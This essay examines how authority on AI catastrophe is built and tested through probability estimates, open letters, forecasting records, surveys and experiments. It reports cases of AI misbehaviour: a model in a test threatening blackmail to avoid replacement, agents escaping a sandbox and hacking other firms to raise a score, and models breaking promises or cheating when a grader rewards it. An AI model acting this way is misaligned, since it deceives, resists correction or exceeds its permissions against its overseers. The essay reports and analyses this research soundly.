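Nobody is yet a generally acknowledged expert on AI catastrophe. The public accepted physicists' authority after seeing what they could do. It has seen AI researchers build systems that write software and prove theorems, but those results show expertise in building AI rather than in AI catastrophe.

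### Probabilities, jargon and signatures

Applying Carr's approach means looking at what these people do in front of an audience, such as giving probabilities. Members of the community ask one another for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and journalists now ask executives for theirs.

Lord Fairfax told the Lords that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Amodei gave that range in a podcast interview in 2023, but he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included people misusing AI and nations fighting over it, as well as failures of the AI itself. Fairfax repeated the numbers without these qualifications. Carr would call this naturalisation, because one person's rough guess in conversation had become an assessment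 by a leading company.

A range such as 10% to 25% sounds calculated, but a listener can't tell whether it was. Probabilities still reveal disagreement better than words do, because "unlikely" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

Specialists and other readers respond differently to technical vocabulary. In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement accompanied by personal comments from some signatories. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the technology kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Colleagues would recognise "update" as the term for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Other readers would notice mainly that she makes predictions and revises them carefully.

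Chan's comment is also an unusual way to claim authority, since admitting to being surprised every few months would normally make a forecaster less credible. Here the admission supports the request, because the signatories argue that even the people closest to the technology can't predict how quickly it will develop.

Signed statements may be the most effective of these performances. The one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023 contains no argument, yet Lord Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith both quoted it nearly three years later. Its force comes from the names and job titles underneath. Readers cannot question the people who signed it, whereas the trainee doctors in Van Braak's recordings could correct their teacher on the spot.

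A signature can be both a performance and sincere. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An engineer who privately favours slowing down may keep quiet for fear of being alone. Once more than a thousand colleagues have signed, they all know that others share their view, which they could not easily have learned through private conversations.

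### Who controls the evidence

Eyal has studied AI safety himself, with Anna Thieser. For a talk in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), they analysed 168 job postings from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the same community. Employers wanted candidates who combined academic rigour with industrial innovation, and independent thought with teamwork. Thieser and Eyal describe AI safety as a "trading zone" between universities, companies, governments and non-profits, where people cooperate without agreeing on exactly what the work is. They concluded that it isn't turning into a profession with fixed boundaries.

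A later version of the study, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, was on the programme of the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting. It adds a map of who publishes with whom, in which researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies, and a set of technical experiments that make speculative dangers tangible, for instance by building a small artificial situation in which a model can misbehave. Because the sociologists selected the publications and experiments, this evidence can show how such work is done but not how common each kind is. Job postings have a different weakness, since they record what employers want to say about themselves.

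The table sets out the main parts of the network that now produces claims about catastrophic risk.

| Part of the network | What it contributes | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Step-by-step accounts of how a disaster could happen | Anyone can write one |
| Access to models | Something to test | Companies, unless they publish the model's weights |
| Model evaluations | Evidence on whether a model can or will take one of the steps | Companies, and outsiders to whom they give access |
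| Incident reports | Cases of misbehaviour in real use | The company that runs the system |
| Safety institutes | Official tests and advice | Governments, often through agreements with companies |

One claim in the Lords debate shows how these parts connect. A common threat model is that an AI system will resist being shut down. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by having its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The testers had left it few options apart from accepting replacement or threatening the engineer, and it often made the threat. After Anthropic published the result, Lord Goldsmith told the Lords that an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" in an experiment, but he didn't mention that the engineer and the company were fictional. His account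 left out detail from the published result, much as Latour's map leaves out detail from the surveyors' records.

Only Anthropic could have run that test before it released the model. Access to unreleased models is therefore what actor-network theorists call an obligatory passage point, as Kanner's clinic was for autism. The comparison is imperfect because several companies compete and outsiders can freely test any model whose weights are public. But those models are usually some months behind the best ones, which are the subject of the most alarming claims.

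Incident reports give companies similar control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The victims could have found traces of a break-in on their own systems, but OpenAI was far better placed to establish the agents' purpose, which is what made the incident relevant to loss of control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development, so the disclosure influenced the debate despite coming from an interested party.

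Employees can also provide evidence from inside AI companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Fortune (2026) described him as having spent three years doing research at the two companies. That is a good reason to believe he knows the mood there, but readers can't check his claim for themselves.

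Few outsiders check research on making AI systems safe. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers in the field and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations at some length. The study is very small, with ten papers and one reader, and Navaie presents it as a pilot for a larger one. Even allowing for the margin of error, the result suggests that fewer than three in ten such papers cite any of these checks.

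Some outside organisations try to judge AI companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with varied external testers. They gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, and that it is risky to have a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe. Mistral had an obvious reason to object, having just come last, but it is right about gatekeeping, because anyone who downloads a model can test it without asking permission.

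### Two statements and the standing behind them

In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They warned that AI systems might soon improve faster than people can understand or control them. One version of the site lists 1,171 signatories, and Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number had passed 1,200 a day after publication. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI are near the top of the list.

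These people are treated as authorities on AI catastrophe because of their standing in machine learning and their positions inside AI companies. Several of their comments rely directly on this background. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI systems can do. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, mentioned tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. An outsider would find it hard to collect such evidence.

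The signatories have also seen firsthand the competitive pressure that, they say, stops any one company from slowing down. But an international agreement on pacing would raise questions of diplomacy and verification, and building language models gives people no special knowledge of either. Two of the commenters compared AI to nuclear energy. That comparison suggests also consulting the inspectors and negotiators who worked on nuclear treaties, but the letter was open only to people at AI companies.

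At least 267 people signed without giving their names publicly. Readers learn almost nothing about these signatories except where they work, so their signatures add little to the statement beyond their employers' standing. The site notes that the personal comments do not necessarily represent any company's views. OpenAI did endorse the idea as a company, in a message that Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

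The November statement draws on many more fields. The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They say the company uses its safety image to win over investors, staff and the public, has weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for regulation that suits it. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

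About 90 selected names appear below the text. They include two Nobel laureates, in economics and physics, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three Fields medallists, two Harvard law professors, two novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. The form for new signatories has fields for a title and an affiliation. The text had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described the signatories by their prizes in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter.

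Most of those prizes have little to do with the charges. A Fields Medal is for mathematics and gives its holder no insight into what Anthropic promised or whom it lobbied, so the mathematicians are what Galanos calls expanding experts. Others have worked on closer subjects. Lawrence Lessig has spent years studying how money influences legislation, and the economist Oliver Hart won the Nobel Prize for work on contracts, which helps explain who controls a company. Thomas Dietterich, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Geoffrey Irving have all published research on AI safety, so they can speak about the conclusion as well as the charges.

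Some of the charges can be checked without an expert. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the center pointed to a February change in Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Anyone can compare the old policy with the new one. It is harder to judge whether the change made the company unsafe, because a company might argue that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead.

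The statement's organisers also present disagreement among its signatories as a credential. Constantin quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, as saying that coalition members "disagree on almost everything". They include Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Agreement between people who usually oppose each other is stronger evidence, because they are less likely to be copying each other. But they all signed a text that one organisation arranged, and they may have had different reasons. The first sentence attributes the warning to Anthropic, so someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still sign because Anthropic's conduct seems hypocritical.

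The November statement relies on Anthropic's authority. Amodei and the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, signed the July letter, as did hundreds of their employees. The November signatories use the company's warnings as part of their case against it, and they do not deny that its leaders and employees understand AI. They attack the company's character and goodwill, which Aristotle thought a speaker needs as well as knowledge. Readers could accept both the letter and the statement and conclude that Anthropic's leaders are well informed about the danger but should not be trusted to manage it.

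### The sceptics' authority

Prominent sceptics draw authority from their credentials in much the same ways. The Living Library reprints part of a 2023 article that introduces LeCun as chief scientist at Meta and joint winner of the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, then quotes him calling fears of doom "preposterously ridiculous". The prize was for work on neural networks and lends no more support to one conclusion than to the other. A peer could accurately tell the Lords either that Turing Award winners are worried or that one of them finds the worry ridiculous.

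The same article quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and speaks as someone who builds the technology. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, speaks from research on the social effects of AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker, another well-known sceptic, is as much an expanding expert as Hawking was. Galanos objected that famous people with little or no experience of programming AI were giving warnings, and the same objection would apply to some famous people who give reassurance.

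Turner's types fit the sceptics too. LeCun is generally acknowledged as an expert on neural networks, and people extend his authority to the question of catastrophe. Gomez's employer has an interest in the answer, as Amodei's does. In the Lords, Baroness Bennett said she doubted that systems like today's would reach human-level intelligence, and cited "increasing numbers of experts" without naming any. Like the worried peers, she relied on people whose claims she could not check.

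Sceptics, by contrast, seldom offer a p(doom) and often use ridicule, as when Whittaker remarked that "ghost stories are contagious". By ridiculing the fear, they suggest that the question doesn't deserve a calculation. That is reasonable if the fear is baseless, but an audience that can't judge the arguments hears only the speaker's confidence. Someone who gives a figure of 1% at least states how large a risk they are dismissing.

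Academic critics also have their own test to pass, which is peer review. Bareis and his co-authors, who criticise the attention given to existential risk, searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 entries. They read the 81 that remained after they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit. In these they found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations and very little about companies' power or the infrastructure that AI needs. *Creating certainty where there is none*, another critical study, by Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, examines the public statements of influential technology commentators.

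Bareis and colleagues chose the databases because they regard indexing as a sign of rigorous scrutiny, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Their method therefore left out most of what LessWrong's members write, along with companies' reports on their tests. The review is good evidence about the journal literature up to 2024, but not about the experiments that Thieser and Eyal study, many of which are more recent and appeared outside journals.

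## Who is an expert on AI catastrophe, and what could show it?

Goldman defines expertise relative to a field, so applying his definition to AI catastrophe first requires specifying the field. If it is machine learning, Hinton and LeCun are both experts, and they contradict each other. If it is AI safety, Yudkowsky has a better claim than most Turing Award winners. If it is the study of rare disasters, some of the best-qualified people have never trained a neural network. The choice of field largely determines who counts as an expert, as it did for lie detectors under the *Frye* standard.

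Croce made fun of fields so narrow that anybody could be an expert in one. AI catastrophe has the opposite problem of being too broad. A forecast of it depends on at least four questions, and hardly anyone is good at answering all of them.

| Question | Competence it calls for | Who plausibly has some | What could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast will AI advance? | Knowledge of AI research, practice at extending trends | AI developers, forecasters | Scored forecasts |
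| Will trained systems pursue unwanted goals? | Understanding of what training does to a model | Safety researchers, AI developers | Experiments on models |
| How will companies and governments respond? | Knowledge of institutions, rivalry and crises | Historians, political scientists, security specialists | Their record in comparable crises |
| What overall probability follows? | Skill with conditional probabilities | Forecasters, statisticians | Accuracy on other questions |

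Combining the answers is a skill of its own. Leaving out deliberate misuse and considering only the danger that people lose control of AI, a pessimist might give an 80% chance that AI powerful enough to overwhelm humanity arrives this century, a 30% chance that it then has dangerous goals, and a 20% chance that nobody stops it in time. Multiplying these gives 4.8%. An optimist who says 50%, 5% and 10% gets 0.25%. The totals differ by a factor of 19, mostly because the two differ sixfold about the system's goals. Better evidence about the speed of AI progress would do little to bring them together, because their estimates on that question already differ by less than a factor of two.

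Multiplying the estimates works only if each one is the probability of an event given that the earlier events have happened. A government that has spent ten years watching weaker systems misbehave will probably respond better than one that has had ten months, so the chance of a good response depends on how fast AI advances. Someone who multiplies the best specialist's estimate for each part without accounting for such dependence can still get the total badly wrong.

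### Four groups with a claim

AI developers use new models months before the public does and know how they were trained, so their views on how fast AI will advance deserve attention. But most of them know only one part of the technology well, and they can build it without knowing how it could cause a disaster. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. Yampolskiy is not neutral, since he puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, but the comparison is fair. Still, a cybersecurity expert does need to know something about software.

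Safety researchers can base a claim to expertise on the fact that they study the goals of trained systems full time. The usual reply is that people who think the danger is imaginary rarely take the job, so agreement among safety researchers partly reflects who applied. This is true, but many fields select for believers in the same way. Few people become exorcists without believing in demons or volcanologists without believing in eruptions. Volcanologists can check their beliefs against instruments and actual eruptions, so safety researchers' claim to expertise depends on whether they have a similar way to check theirs.

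Forecasters base their claim to expertise on their record. The best of them, called superforecasters, have done unusually well on questions about politics and economics, and are used to making numerical forecasts and revising them. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. People who had done well on these were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who had done badly, so short-term accuracy gives no reason so far to trust either the more worried or the less worried forecasters on extinction. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and individually they did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than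 a typical individual's, which is a reason to ask many people instead of looking for a single expert.

The economist Tyler Cowen made the case for counting security specialists as experts in a 2023 column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?*. They regularly deal with dangerous threats and study how one destructive act can spread through a society, and Cowen had not seen large numbers of them resign to warn about AI. The lack of resignations is weak evidence, because officials seldom resign publicly over anything, and their silence means little unless they have studied the question. Security specialists are also used to human enemies, whose aims are easier to guess than an AI's. But their claim to expertise has become stronger since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, because computer-security specialists know how to contain an intruder,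 whatever its aims.

Cowen also argued that people's views about AI mostly follow from their priors, meaning what they already believed about the world. His own priors included the beliefs that decentralised societies are fairly robust and that intellectuals easily talk themselves into expecting doom. He then asked who the experts are on which priors are realistic. It is hard to name a profession with this expertise. Historians can list many upheavals that humanity survived, but their records could not include one that killed everyone.

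### Do sceptics just not know the research?

Field surveyed AI experts to find out how familiar they are with ideas from AI safety. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, about two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Roughly ten (9%) were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey.

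Respondents rated how well they knew several terms, including *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any goal. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of the term. A third knew as little about the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI to pursue what people want.

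People who knew the terms tended to worry more. Among those who knew a lot about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead to knowledge, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to seek out the literature than people who find the idea silly. And knowledge can correlate with belief whether or not the belief is well founded. Someone who can explain what a trine is probably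 believes in astrology more than the average person does, but astronomers' rejection of astrology isn't due to a lack of reading about it. Someone who can explain herd immunity probably worries more about measles than average, and has good reason to.

In a small experiment, Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rate the same statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The ratings barely changed. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the argument, since a clear statement of it should then have shifted at least some of them. It is weak because a few minutes of reading is much less than knowing the literature, and because the sample was too small to reveal a modest effect. A better test would be to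 pay a random half of a large group of researchers to take a proper course, and compare the two halves a year later.

Someone can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half the respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 41% knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model in machine-learning textbooks, yet no one denied that they were experts on AI.

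The respondents also don't divide neatly into worriers and sceptics. While 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a danger can deserve serious work even if newspapers exaggerate it.

### How the MIT study chose its experts

The MIT study covers far more people and risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from biased decisions to weapons. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Assuming no new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic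 outcome within five years. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, or 12% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did that much damage in 2005. Five risks stayed above 10% even with precautions, and one of them was environmental harm, so the experts were not giving human extinction a one-in-ten chance. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

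Readers can't work out the overall chance of catastrophe from the separate risks, either, because it depends on how the risks are related. With 18 risks at 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined figure, and they warn against inferring one from the results.

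MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited its panel by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public self-nomination form, and approaching others through professional networks. The first two routes led to 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, safety organisation or think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The paper mentions staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, risk specialists from financial services, professors and government policymakers.

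These criteria mostly measure recognition. Meeting them means that an employer hired the person or readers took up their work, but neither had necessarily checked whether the person's predictions come true. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense is unlikely to have worked on it for two years or to volunteer for the panel. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people may specialise in what worries them most. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned than other experts. In the Delphi method, participants also read each other's answers, which can correct mistakes but means their judgments are no longer independent.

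The study is good evidence of what people who work on AI risk believe. A reader would need some reason to think those beliefs are accurate before treating the study as a measurement of the risk itself.

### Questions that science can pose but not answer

For some questions, such a reason is very hard to get. *Trans-science as a vocation* (Eyal, 2019) explains Alvin Weinberg's idea of trans-science by comparing it with the sociologist Max Weber's earlier argument that scientists can tell people how to reach a goal but not which goal to choose. Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, noticed in 1972 that there are also purely factual questions scientists can't practically answer. Researchers would need eight billion mice to find out with 95% confidence whether very low doses of radiation cause cancer. They would have to build a thousand nuclear reactors and wait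 10,000 years to measure how often extremely rare reactor accidents happen.

Governments still have to decide whether to build the reactor, so they ask scientists, who give their judgement based on incomplete data. Eyal thinks it is irresponsible for experts to say only that science has reached its limits, because tobacco companies and opponents of climate policy have used that admission to delay action. Experts should admit the uncertainty and still say which conclusion the evidence favours.

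This advice doesn't help an audience whose experts lean in different directions. Weinberg hoped that open argument between opposing scientists would settle their disputes, as it does in court. Eyal objects that a court has a judge whose ruling counts, whereas people appeal to science in these disputes because they don't respect any other judge. The dispute over AI has no such judge either.

The overall probability of an AI catastrophe is trans-scientific in Weinberg's sense, since nobody can repeat the development of AI a thousand times and count how often it ends in catastrophe. How governments would respond is nearly as hard to study, though nuclear arms control and past pandemics offer rough comparisons. But researchers get new measurements of AI progress every few months, and they can study what training does to a model by running the same model hundreds of times.

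Weinberg's difficulty also applies when misbehaviour is rare. If a model behaves well in all 300 trials of a test, a researcher can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, because a model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

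### Forecasts with results

The 2022 tournament asked for forecasts of AI scores on three tests and of the year when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and specialists gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the specialists did so by less.

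Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a different group, 421 people who mostly heard about the survey through a newsletter and posts on X. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against an actual 82%) and much too low for the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). So people who fear catastrophe can predict AI progress fairly well, and their bad misses were mostly underestimates. This counts against the idea that they are simply carried away by hype, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those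 who expected it later.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly collects predictions from computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the professions, so the choice of profession may matter less than people think on questions about progress. However, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of warnings from the heads of AI companies about imminent superintelligence.

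The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one of the panel's later forecasts, made in the spring of 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project has scored its own scenario, AI 2027, in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The project may be generous in scoring itself, but others can repeat the comparison because the predictions are in writing.

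Good forecasting scores on AI progress may do little to settle the larger dispute. In one project, a group of worried specialists put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a group made up mainly of sceptical superforecasters put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

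### An experiment on what models aim at

Experiments can address the main disagreement between the pessimist and the optimist, which was about goals. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores what the model does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety researchers have long warned that this could produce a *reward-seeking* model, one that aims for a high score instead of what its developers want. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that shares the developers' aims.

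Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They then trained two versions of each copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other version's documents reversed this. The researchers then gave each version a programming task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

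| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Copy from late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two late versions started as the same model and faced the same task, so the difference must come from the documents. The difference was much smaller in the early copy, which suggests that training made the model's honesty depend more on what the grader rewards.

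Other results support this reading. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. The team also tried harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and European law against one another in pairs. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader, while the balance among the other three changed little. To check the method, the team trained other models to please one particular authority, and the method usually identified the right one. The exception was a model that had learned to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

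The experiment covers one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The team had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding nothing in another model might only mean that the documents didn't work. Breaking a promise about an editing tool is also far less serious than a catastrophe. The result supports one step in the argument, that ordinary training can produce an aim that developers did not want. It doesn't show whether safety training would remove that aim, or whether a more capable system with it would do great harm.

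Still, readers can see the difference between 87% and 9% without a theory of expertise, and a gap that stayed at 16 points would have counted against the warning. Only OpenAI could supply the copies of o3, but Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that anyone can download, along with a version that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. On one question of style, the average shift towards the grader was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. Outsiders can check at least the 33-point figure. Safety researchers therefore have measurements somewhat like those volcanologists get from their instruments, but no AI catastrophe has yet tested their warnings.

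### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

A sociologist can trace how the fear of AI catastrophe spread from a web forum to the House of Lords with the help of famous physicists and a campaign group. True beliefs also have origins, so this history doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. Some readers will conclude that it does, which is the genetic fallacy of inferring that a belief is false from its origin. Likewise, LeCun's denial gained authority from his prize and his job at Meta, but that doesn't show that the danger is real.

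Origins still matter when an expert was picked for holding a view and would have stated it whether or not it was true. Suppose a reader gives a 5% chance that some danger is real, and then an expert warns about it. The reader thinks this expert would give the warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning should raise the reader's estimate to (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 17%. Now the reader learns that a sponsor picked the expert for being alarmed, and that this expert would have given the warning 80% of the time in either case. The estimate should go back to 5%, not to zero, because the discovery cancels the evidence from the warning without adding any evidence against the danger. The same calculation applies to an expert whom a company picked for being reassuring.

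We should trust a claim less when its history shows that people would have endorsed it whether or not it was true. The cigarette manufacturers' research committee is a clear example. A long list of signatures should also count for less if most of the signatories relied on the same two or three people, and a series of published tests should count for less if the company could hide the ones it disliked.

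When people learn that a supposed expert lacks relevant expertise, how much confidence they should lose in their view depends on what other grounds they had for it. Someone who worried about AI only because Hawking did should worry less on learning that he had done no research on it, but someone who read Russell's argument and found it sound has no such reason to worry less. The same distinction applies between people who dismissed the danger because a Turing Award winner did and people who dismissed it after studying LeCun's reasons.

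Learning how someone gained their authority can be a reason to trust them, if the audience that conferred it has a good record of picking competent people. If people on both sides have jobs or reputations that depend on their answer, pointing this out about only one side is a debating trick. A consistent reader discounts both sides and looks at whatever evidence remains.

Apollo Research exists partly to look for deceptive behaviour in AI, so its staff may be keener to publish a 78-point gap than no gap. That is a good reason to ask what other tests they ran and to try the experiment on another company's model. If independent researchers found the same gap there, Apollo's motives would no longer be a reason to doubt it.
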